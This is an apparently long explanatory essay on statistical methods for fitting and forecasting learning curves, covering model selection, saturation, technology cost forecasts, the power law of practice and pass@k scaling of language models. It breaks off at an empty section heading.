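The amount of random scatter in a test score depends on the true value. On a benchmark of 100 independent questions, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points if the true value is 50%, but only about 2 points if it is 95%. Kadie therefore modelled the scatter along with the curve and used maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Least squares is the special case in which errors are normally distributed and equally large everywhere. In Kadie's opening example, the fitted curve predicted 78.8% accuracy at 218 training examples and a ceiling of 86.2%. A run with 218 examples came very close to the predicted accuracy. No experiment can check the ceiling directly, because that would take unlimited examples.

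### The price of extra parameters

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, even when the extra flexibility only captures noise. Two common scores correct for this:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates which curve would best predict new data of the same kind. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, estimates which curve is most likely to have produced the data, assuming that one of the candidates did.

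With 20 data points, an extra parameter has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 10% to improve a model's AIC, and by about 14% to improve its BIC. AIC should be stricter for short series. With ten points, the standard small-sample correction raises the penalty for a fourth parameter from 2 to 6, so that parameter has to cut the squared errors by 45%. Many series on AI progress are about this short, so curves with both a ceiling and a free starting date are hard to justify.

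A gap of 2 in AIC is weak evidence for the curve with the lower score, and a gap of 10 is strong evidence, but the formulas assume independent errors. If 20 AI models all take the same set of tasks, a quirk of those tasks affects all 20 results, and the gap overstates the evidence. Forecasters also cannot compare the score of a curve fitted to raw values with the score of one fitted to logarithms unless they correct for the change of scale.

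Leave-one-out validation compares curves without counting their parameters. The forecaster removes one data point, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. The average error is the score. For a time series, this mostly tests interpolation, because the removed point usually has neighbours on both sides. Rival curves lie close together between known points, so the test barely separates them.

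Epoch AI drops each observation in turn and checks whether a different curve then performs best. Any curve that beats the overall best in at least 5% of these reruns is treated as tied with it. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique and not a formal test, but it does reveal when a result depends on one unusual model.

### What a high R² can hide

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. When data rise steadily, almost any rising curve gives a high R². For example, suppose a quantity doubles every year exactly and is measured without error for ten years. A straight line fitted to these data on log-log axes, as if they followed a power law, has an R² of 0.91 if the years are numbered 1 to 10 and 0.993 if they are numbered 11 to 20, even though the measurements are the same.

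The fitted power law in the second case has an exponent of about 10.4. The true value is 58% above the power law's forecast one year after the last measurement, and 19 times higher after ten years.

The residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the fitted curve, show that the curve is wrong. The measurements are 32% above the curve in the first year, 17% below it in the middle and 31% above it at the end. Residuals from the right curve would scatter without a pattern. A run of positive residuals, then negative, then positive again means that the data bend more than the fitted curve does.

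Moving the time origin has this effect because an exponential is the limit of a power law:

(1 + gt/k)^k → e^(gt) as k grows

A power law with a large exponent and an origin far in the past is almost an exponential. If both the origin and the exponent are free to vary, the power law can match any exponential as closely as one likes, so a slightly better fit is no evidence for it. The origin, which Epoch AI's power law includes, also counts as a parameter. A fit with an implausibly early origin and an enormous exponent is evidence for an exponential.

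Leaving out a floor can also make a fitted curve predict errors that are far too low. Suppose an error rate is 10% plus 40%/√D, where D is the amount of training data in some unit. It falls from 50% at D = 1 to 14% at D = 100. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes gives about 26% at D = 10, compared with a true value of 23%, so moderately noisy data over this range would not rule out the line. But at D = 10,000 the line predicts an error of 3.9%, while the true error is 10.4% and can never fall below 10%. Omitting the floor can also bias the choice of family, because an error that decays exponentially to a floor flattens on semi-log axes, as a power law does, and can be mistaken for one.

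The best-known warning about log-log plots, *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), concerns power laws in how often values of each size occur, such as the populations of cities, rather than in how a system improves. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to the logarithm of a histogram gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5, while maximum likelihood recovered 2.50. They recommend estimating the exponent and the value above which the power law holds, testing whether data drawn from that power law would deviate from it as much as the observed data do, and then comparing the power law with rivals by their likelihoods. Of 24 datasets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, only some passed.

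That bias does not affect growth curves. It arises because a histogram has very few counts in its tail, and logarithms distort small counts. A growth curve is a series of measurements, and least squares on logarithms is a sound way to fit it if the errors are proportional. The recipe's logic still applies. The best-fitting power law may describe the data poorly, the range over which it is fitted needs separate justification, and a rival curve may fit better even if the power law passes a test on its own.

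### Forecasting data the curve has not seen

A held-out test imitates real forecasting by hiding the later data. In expanding-window validation, the forecaster fits each curve to the earliest data, predicts everything after it, then adds the next data point and repeats. Epoch AI starts with at least four or five points and records the errors for the next point and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance, so it could not pick whichever period favoured a particular curve.

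This test needs no correction for the number of parameters, because a curve that has fitted the noise will predict badly. However, neighbouring windows share most of their data, so thirty forecasts may contain little more information than five independent ones. Accurate forecasts over six months are also weak evidence that a curve will hold for five years. Even with this design, several accelerating curves performed about equally well on individual AI measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

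### When a ceiling becomes visible

Saturation is particularly hard to test in advance, and the logistic curve shows exactly how hard. Dividing the logistic, y = K/(1 + b·e^(−rx)), by the exponential that it follows early on, (K/b)·e^(rx), gives

logistic/exponential = 1 − y/K

The logistic therefore falls short of the continuing exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached.

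| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall | Exponential ÷ logistic | Timing, in early doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 before the inflection |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 before |
| 50% | 2 | at the inflection |
| 75% | 4 | 1.6 after |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 after |

If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two, the gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it initially follows does not exceed the uncertainty until the inflection point. For a quantity that starts out doubling every seven months, the logistic curve takes 22 months to go from 10% below the exponential to 50% below it. The uncertainty in AI measurements can be at least this large. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 extended more than a factor of two above and below the estimate.

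Averaging many measurements can reveal a smaller gap. If 16 independent measurements fall at about the same point on the curve, their average is uncertain by a factor of 1.19, and a shortfall of 16% becomes noticeable. Errors that all the measurements share, such as those from a badly timed set of tasks, do not average out.

The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the original exponential. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate its growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate can account for much of the bend. Suppose nine evenly spaced, perfectly accurate measurements run from 1% of the ceiling to the inflection point. The best-fitting exponential grows about 13% more slowly than the original. The last measurement lies 17% below this fitted curve, and the others are all within 12% of it. Someone with noisy data could therefore reach the inflection point and still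 mistake the curve for an exponential.

Fitting a logistic directly means estimating its ceiling from the data. To test how accurate that estimate is, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistics to artificial data generated from S-curves. If the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Both conditions are demanding, and a forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot check the first. The 20% also leaves out the risk that the true curve has another shape, because the simulated data came from logistics.

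In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports from more than 15,000 of his own fits that logistic fits are generally biased towards a low ceiling, and that noisier data make the bias worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is fair for one forecast. But his correction depends on his judgement of what is reasonable, so another forecaster could get a different ceiling from the same data.

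### How well simple trends have predicted technology

The largest tests of these methods use the costs of industrial products. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected annual costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from chemicals and transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to a past date and forecasting the years that followed. The comparison used 37,745 forecast errors.

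Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind, as expected, because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. Forecast errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

The most flexible formulas did worse. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one that combines Wright's and Moore's laws. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. Another formula, which uses both annual and cumulative production, did worse at long range, which they attribute to its extra parameter.

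The square root of the typical error, measured in base-10 logarithms, started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast therefore missed the true cost by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, changed the error model. Nagy and colleagues had assumed that costs scatter around a fixed trend line, so that a bad year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Their forecasts start from the latest cost instead of from the trend line, and were more accurate on average, especially at short range. The expected squared error is

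K²·((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which shifts the forecast by an amount proportional to τ. With five past changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about 3.2 times the error 5 years ahead. Using 16 past changes instead of 5 reduces the typical error at 20 years by about a third.

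Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from six years of data. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. Allowing each year's shock to carry over into the next accounted for the difference. Forecasts based on more years of data were more accurate, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most the main test could accommodate. This suggests that growth rates were fairly stable.

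Their forecast for solar panels has a wide range even with 33 years of data. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year. Putting their parameters into the formula gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, and one standard deviation is a factor of 2.8 in either direction. They put the probability that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

This record probably makes simple trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole history, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Nagy and colleagues also did not test any formula with a floor, so we can infer little from the good performance of Wright's and Moore's laws about how a saturating curve would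 have done.

Weak evidence suggests that the forecasts err in both directions. Beyond 11 years, costs in Farmer and Lafond's data fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though few technologies had long enough records to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of similar studies, describes a comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Costs fell faster than every method predicted. In another case, a Moore's law fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 gave ranges that contained every observation from 2014 to 2018.

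### Forecasts of levelling off

Solar power also has the best-known series of forecasts that predicted saturation too early. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios for each energy source. According to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's news outlet Unearthed, the 2002 to 2010 editions projected between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar installations in 2015, compared with an actual figure of 50 gigawatts.

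The IEA made the same kind of error each year. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA's central scenario kept annual installations at about their current level. When the next year's figure was higher, the IEA raised the starting point and drew another flat line. Annual installations are the slope of total capacity, so each flat line placed the inflection point of total capacity in the current year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the 2018 scenario even had installations declining until 2035.

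The IEA replies that its scenarios show the effect of existing policies and are not forecasts. Koomey finds the scenarios inconsistent even on those terms. Solar had grown exponentially for years under existing policies, and panels became 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so he sees no reason for growth to stop as soon as the scenario begins. Commercial projections, which were meant as forecasts, were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120–125 gigawatts through 2024. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during the pandemic.

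A study of every IEA *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The IEA's large errors concerned a young technology that was growing exponentially from a small base, and data from that stage contain the least information about a ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly and wrongly showed steady declines levelling off. These collections of failures are not a fair sample, because charts of accurate forecasts rarely become famous. Saturation can sometimes be predicted when the ceiling is estimated from evidence other than a bend in the curve. In 1956, while oil production in the United States was still rising, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that it would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He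 based the ceiling on estimates that the country could extract 150 to 200 billion barrels in total.

Epidemiologists can likewise forecast the end of an outbreak's exponential phase if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people are susceptible. Astral Codex Ten's other example is the airspeed record, where an engineer could have calculated that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h. In each case the forecaster can estimate the ceiling from knowledge of the process, without waiting for the inflection point.

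Such a ceiling applies only to the process the forecaster analysed. The speeds of propeller aircraft levelled off, but jets took over and the speed record continued to rise. In 2018, shale drilling carried American oil production past its 1970 peak. A forecast of saturation therefore needs two arguments, one that the present method will reach its limit and one that no other method will replace it in time.

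When nobody understands the process well enough for either argument, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default, under which a trend's median remaining life is about equal to its current age. In the simplest version, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting another t. For a trend seven years old, that gives a 22% chance of a change within two years and a 50% chance within seven. The rule assumes that the forecaster found the trend at a random point in its life. That assumption fails for someone who starts looking for a ceiling because funds or materials are running short, and they should expect the change sooner.

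## Checking whether averaging has produced a power law

A power law can fit past data closely and forecast later data well without describing any individual learner. If every learner improves exponentially but at very different rates, the average of their curves can look like a power law. The psychologists' dispute about practice centres on this effect. AI researchers found the same effect in 2024 when they let language models attempt each test problem thousands of times.

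### How exponentials add up to a power law

Suppose each learner starts with a gap of 1 between current performance and the best possible performance. The gap after t trials is e^(−rt), and the rate r differs from learner to learner. The gamma distribution is a convenient description of the differences, because it covers positive quantities with a small or large spread. Its density is

f(r) = b^a·r^(a−1)·e^(−br)/Γ(a)

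The shape a determines how much learners differ, b sets the scale, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean rate is a/b, and the standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√a. To average the learners' curves, multiply e^(−rt) by this density and integrate over all rates. The two exponentials merge into one:

average gap = (b^a/Γ(a))·∫ r^(a−1)·e^(−(b+t)r) dr

The integral equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a, so

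average gap = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

Once t is much larger than b, this is almost exactly a power law with exponent −a.

With a = 1 and b = 10, the mean rate is 0.1. After 100 trials the average gap is 1/11, or about 0.09, while a learner with the mean rate has a gap of e^(−10), about 0.00005. The average is about 2,000 times larger mainly because of the slowest learners. The 18% with rates below 0.02 account for 89% of the remaining gap. The average gap shrinks at about 10% per trial at the start and only 0.9% per trial after 100 trials, although each learner's rate has stayed the same.

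The size of the effect depends on how much learners differ. The table keeps the mean rate at 0.1 and varies the spread.

| Standard deviation of rates ÷ mean | Average gap after 10 trials | After 30 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical learners) | 37% | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 37% | 5.2% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 41% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 9% |

When learners' rates vary by only 10%, their average curve is practically exponential over any range an experiment could measure. Averaging is a plausible source of a power law only if some learners are several times faster than others.

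In the long run, the average gap depends only on the slowest learners. Any distribution of rates whose density behaves like r^(a−1) near zero eventually produces a power law with exponent −a, and the gamma distribution just makes the algebra exact. If there is a minimum rate above zero, the power law eventually ends. Adding 0.01 to every rate in the example multiplies the average gap by e^(−0.01t), which lowers it by 10% at trial 10, by 63% at trial 100 and by almost 100% at trial 1,000. This change would be hard to detect in data from only the first few dozen trials.

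### The law of practice

Early studies of practice usually averaged response times over participants and found power laws. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) lists a 1926 study by Snoddy among them. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the pattern famous in 1981. They collected 15 experiments on motor skills, perception, memory and problem solving, averaged the data from each over its participants, and found a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15. Many later theorists of cognition took this "power law of practice" as a fact to explain.

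Newell and Rosenbloom's own explanation was that, with practice, people learn to recognise familiar patterns, or chunks, and respond to each as a unit. Small patterns recur often, so people learn them early. Larger patterns save more time but seldom come up. In a row of ten lights that are each on or off at random, any given pattern of the first two lights appears in a quarter of trials, but any given pattern of all ten appears in one trial in 1,024. Each person's learning therefore slows down, and how closely it follows a power law depends on how fast the number of patterns grows with their size.

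One person may also have several learning processes that run at different speeds. The fast ones finish early, so later improvement comes only from the slow ones. If so, the algebra of averaging applies within a single learner, and the power law accurately describes that person's improvement.

Newell and Rosenbloom used a more general power law that lets the curve start before the first measured trial. The gap is β·(N + P)^(−r), where N is the number of trials in the experiment and P is the practice people had before it. The average of exponentials with gamma-distributed rates has exactly this form, with P equal to b. A fitted value of P = 10 could therefore mean that participants arrived with ten trials' worth of experience, or that they had none and learned at different rates.

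In 1956, William Estes warned about inferring the form of individual curves from group averages in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*. Some curves keep their form when averaged. For example, the mean of many straight lines is a straight line with the mean intercept and the mean slope. But the mean of exponentials with different rates is not an exponential, because the rate is in the exponent.

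In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted power and exponential curves to unaveraged data, keeping each person and each condition separate. The data comprised 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential usually fitted individuals better, and they proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law.

That comparison may have been biased against the power law. Two curves with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility, so the exponential might have fit the data better by fitting noise. People also sometimes improve slowly at first, for instance while they still work out each answer instead of remembering it. A power law falls fastest at the beginning, so a slow start worsens its fit more than it worsens an exponential's.

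Evans and colleagues, who included all three authors of the 2000 study, tested both possibilities on 17 of the data sets. They compared the models with an approximation to leave-one-out validation, which penalises flexibility of any kind. They also gave each curve a version with a delay. The delayed exponential is

gap = β·(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

Here β is the initial gap, and τ controls the delay. The curve is an ordinary exponential when τ = 0 and a falling logistic when τ is positive. For τ above 1, the gap shrinks slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. With r = 0.1 and τ = 20, the gap takes 31 trials to halve but falls to 5% of its initial size by trial 60.

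The delayed exponential was the best model in 11 of the 17 data sets and the ordinary exponential in four. A delayed power law was best in the remaining two, both on mental arithmetic, but in one of them the margin was very narrow. The ordinary power law was best in none. The slow start had probably distorted the earlier comparison in only one data set.

The power law also gave implausible values at both ends of the curve. For one person learning a complex sequence of key presses, the exponential fit gave a typical response time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.7 seconds after extensive practice. The power-law fit gave 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, and 0.11 seconds is too short for anyone to complete the sequence.

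Evans and colleagues also applied the delayed exponential to an eighteenth data set, on alphabet arithmetic. In this task, people check statements such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet until, with practice, they can remember the answer. The change from counting to remembering was sharp in 71% of the practice series. The delayed exponential fitted better than the other three curves, but it fitted badly where people occasionally went back to counting after they had begun to remember.

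### Several curves in one learner

Averaging also conceals abrupt changes. Suppose each learner masters a task all at once, with a 10% chance of doing so on each trial. The share of learners who have not yet mastered it falls by 10% per trial, so the group average is a smooth exponential even though no individual improves gradually.

Donner and Hardy (2015) looked for such breaks in data from Lumosity, a commercial website for cognitive training, in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*. They analyzed 25,280 learning curves from 22,460 people. Each curve had 500 scores on one of four tasks, such as deciding whether a symbol matches the previous one. When averaged over people, the scores on every task followed a single power law with an R² above 0.99. By the usual model-selection criteria, a single power law also described these averages better than one with several pieces.

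Two or three power laws joined end to end usually described an individual's scores best. After subtracting an estimate of measurement noise, Donner and Hardy found that a single power law explained 86.0% of the variance in individual scores and the piecewise version explained 90.7%. Scores dropped at 78% of the joins. In more than 80% of cases, the new curve overtook the continuation of the old one within 50 exercises. They interpret the joins as changes of strategy, in which people give up a familiar method for one that is worse at first and better later.

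Donner and Hardy mainly compared one curve with several, so their result does not contradict the exponential law of practice. Piecewise exponentials explained 90.43% of the variance, compared with 90.57% for piecewise power laws with the same number of parameters. The difference is small and may also depend on the vertical axis, because Donner and Hardy converted the scores into ranks and then into a normal distribution before fitting, whereas Evans and colleagues fitted response times in seconds.

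The number of joins is less certain than their existence. When Donner and Hardy tested their selection method on simulated curves, it wrongly split 18% of the single power laws and missed the joins in 22% of the curves that had them. The participants were also unusual because they had all chosen to complete at least 500 exercises.

People have much less opportunity to change strategy in a controlled experiment with clear instructions than during months of unsupervised practice. This may be why a single smooth curve usually fit each person's data well enough in Evans and colleagues' study but not in Donner and Hardy's. A single power law was not the best description of most individuals in either study.

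### Repeated attempts at a benchmark

Language models produce different answers when they attempt the same problem several times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

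Coverage c often followed an approximate law in the number of attempts k:

−ln c ≈ a·k^(−b)

When coverage is high, −ln c is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. At 95% coverage, for example, −ln c is 0.051 and the unsolved share is 0.05. The law therefore amounts to a power law in the failure rate. The curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs clearly departed from this law.

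On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average failure rate of 17.1% after 100 attempts and 1.56% after 10,000. A power law through these two points has an exponent of about −0.5, so cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

The failure rate on a single problem cannot follow a power law in the number of independent attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k. A problem with a failure rate of 17.1% after 100 attempts would have a failure rate of about 10^(−77) after 10,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had given to the Pythia family of models. The failure rate fell exponentially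 on each problem, while the average over problems followed a power law.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is almost equal to e^(−pk), so a problem's success rate corresponds to a learner's rate, and the number of attempts corresponds to time. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the failure rate falls as k^(−b) in the long run if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also prove that, under mild conditions, no other behaviour near zero gives that result. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 1% of problems remain unsolved after 99 attempts.

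A density proportional to p^(b−1) means that the number of problems with success rates below p is proportional to p^b. With b = 0.5, as in the MATH example, a tenth of the problems with success rates below 1% have success rates below 0.01%. If very hard problems are rarer than this rule implies for every positive b, averaging does not produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to densities that vanish as fast as e^(−c/p) near zero. The failure rate then falls at least as fast as an exponential in the square root of k, so it falls faster than any power law, but it can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

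One benchmark in the data of Brown and colleagues lacks a range of hard problems. On 127 grade-school problems from GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. After about 50 attempts, that one problem accounts for nearly all the remaining failure, so the average failure rate falls as a single exponential rather than as a power law.

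Problems at the other extreme, which a model can never solve, add a floor to the failure rate. On 87 of 140 programming problems, the same model did not succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Some of these may be impossible for it and others may have a success rate of one in a million, but 10,000 attempts are too few to tell which.

Nobody has established why success rates should have the required distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers choose problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to be interested in results that follow a power law. *DecompRL* (2026) interprets the distribution differently. If a problem's difficulty is the logarithm of the number of attempts it typically needs, the law found by Brown and colleagues corresponds to a Gumbel distribution of difficulty. This distribution arises when a quantity is the maximum of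 many others, as it would be if each problem were as hard as its hardest component. That explains the curve only if problems really have such components, and we can't tell that from the fit alone.

### How many attempts a forecast needs

Most evaluations make far fewer than 10,000 attempts per problem, so researchers extrapolate to larger numbers of attempts. If a model attempts every problem in a test once and solves half of them, it might have a 50% chance on each problem, in which case ten attempts would leave about 0.1% unsolved. Its success rates might instead be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would leave about 9% unsolved. Or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the others, which would leave 50% unsolved. All three predict the same result for the first attempt, so a test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish them, however many problems it contains.

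Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, extend this argument to any number of attempts. The counts of successes in n attempts per problem determine the average failure rate for up to n attempts, but generally leave a range of possible values for more than n. Singh and Singh construct two distributions of success rates that give identical results for 64 attempts per problem. Under one, the average failure rate for k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which approaches a power law as k grows, while under the other it eventually falls exponentially. Distinguishing the two requires more attempts per problem, however many problems are tested.

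The uncertainty comes from not knowing how hard the unsolved problems are. Suppose 10% of problems remain unsolved after 16 attempts. Another 16 attempts will reduce this to 1% if all problems are equally hard, but leave it at 10% if the unsolved problems are impossible. Apart from sampling error, the true value for 32 attempts lies between these two, and the range widens rapidly with more attempts.

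Using the full counts of successes narrows the range of possible failure rates, but how much varies greatly. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' results for four combinations of model and benchmark to calculate which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be consistent with 16 attempts per problem. The highest possible rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for the two MATH cases. These figures are for an unlimited number of problems of the same kind, so a real test with 128 problems would leave more uncertainty.

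Forecasters can narrow the range further by assuming a family of distributions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculated the average curve from it, instead of fitting a line to the average on log-log axes. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error of the estimate about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) improves the method by directing further attempts to the hardest problems, because whether a model solves a problem 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects the failure rate after many attempts.

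*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyses a similar procedure, which drops each problem as soon as the model solves it. The remaining problems become harder on average with every round, just as slow learners come to account for most of the average gap. If the original density of success rates p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the success rates of the remaining problems approach a beta distribution. One can then estimate the power-law exponent from how fast coverage grows with the number of attempts.

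Singh and Singh do not object to such assumptions, but they insist that the resulting forecasts are conditional on them. In the GSM8K case, when they used smoothed estimates of the success rates, a forecast that assumed a beta distribution understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. A smooth distribution fitted to 126 fairly easy problems can easily miss one very hard problem. Extra attempts at hard problems help to find such cases, but they do not by themselves determine what happens at much larger numbers of attempts.

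### Fitting individuals first

To check whether averaging has produced a power law, researchers should fit both a power law and an exponential to the separate series for each person, task or problem, and average only afterwards. Both curves should include a limit where one is possible. Separate fits are unreliable when the series are short and noisy. Evans and colleagues dealt with this by fitting everyone at once in a hierarchical model, which gives each person a separate curve but assumes that the parameters come from a common distribution.

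The next step is to average the fitted individual curves and compare the result with the observed average. If exponentials with the estimated rates reproduce the power law, there is no need for a theory in which individual learning slows down. If the individual curves still look like power laws, averaging over people cannot be the whole explanation. Each person's curve may itself be an average, because one person's score often combines many items or skills. Evans and colleagues therefore treated different test items as separate conditions. A power law can also arise within one learner when the parts of a task occur with very unequal, heavy-tailed frequencies.

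A quicker test uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the gaps. The logarithm of e^(−rt) is −rt, so the geometric mean of exponentials is an exponential with the mean rate. In the example with a = 1 and b = 10, the arithmetic mean after 100 trials is 0.09 and the geometric mean is 0.00005. The geometric mean of power laws is also a power law, so if the curve is still a power law under the geometric mean, it did not come from mixing exponentials. The test requires subtracting each learner's limit first, and it fails if any gap is zero.

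Measurement noise can make a learning curve look like a power law even when learners don't differ. Suppose the true error rate falls from 20% to 5% and then to 1%, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the scorer replaces negative values with zero, the average recorded rates are 20.1%, 7.0% and 4.5%. The curve appears to flatten because these replacements raise the average most when the true rate is near zero. Taking more measurements of this kind does not remove the bias, so the fit needs an error model that includes the floor at zero.

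Sometimes the average is what you need. An employer who trains a hundred people needs to know their combined output, including that of the slow learners. With the rates in the example, an exponential with the mean rate would understate the group's remaining gap after 100 trials by a factor of 2,000. The group's power law gives the right total, but it would be a poor forecast for almost any individual. It also stops being right for the group if slow learners drop out.

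A developer deciding how many attempts to run on a benchmark also needs the average failure rate, provided that something can recognise a correct answer. Computer code has tests and formal proofs have proof checkers, but ordinary mathematics problems usually have neither. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, but the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

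The exponent of an average curve depends on both the model and the problems. Removing the hardest problems from a benchmark would make the failure rate fall faster with repeated attempts, even though the model would be no better at any of the remaining problems.

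## What machine learning curves look like against data and compute

Machine-learning experiments give the cleanest evidence on the shape of learning curves because the experimenter sets the amount of data or compute. A researcher can train a network on a million examples, then train an identical one from scratch on two million. Psychologists cannot reset a person in this way, and nobody can rerun the history of an industry. Most large experiments have found that error falls as a power law towards a floor, though some results favour other curves.

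### The floor

The usual formula is

L = E + c·x^(−a)

Here L is the error or loss, x is the resource, a is the exponent and E is the floor. Only the second term, the reducible part, shrinks as x grows.

Part of the error floor is unavoidable because the input does not determine the answer. For example, no amount of preceding text can show exactly which word a writer will choose next. The rest is what a particular method would still get wrong with unlimited data.

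Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field, give a case where both parts can be calculated. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Suppose points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a point at position z has the label "yes" with probability z. After n examples the expected error rate is

1/3 + (3n + 5)/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

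The method's error rate is 50% after one example and 34.4% after ten, and it approaches a floor of 33.3%. The best possible rule, which answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above one half, is wrong 25% of the time. Random labels therefore account for 25 points of the floor, and the method accounts for the other 8.3. A different method could remove the method's share, so a fitted floor is not necessarily a limit on what machines can learn.

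Leaving out E bends the log-log line. Differentiating the formula gives the steepness of the curve on log-log axes:

steepness = a·(L − E)/L

The steepness equals a only when the floor is negligible. Suppose E is 1.7, the reducible part also starts at 1.7, and a is 0.3. The steepness is 0.15 at the start, 0.06 after a hundredfold increase in x, and 0.018 after a ten-thousandfold increase. A straight-line fit therefore gives an exponent that depends on the range of the data, and that exponent cannot be compared with one from a fit that includes a floor.

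### The main scaling laws

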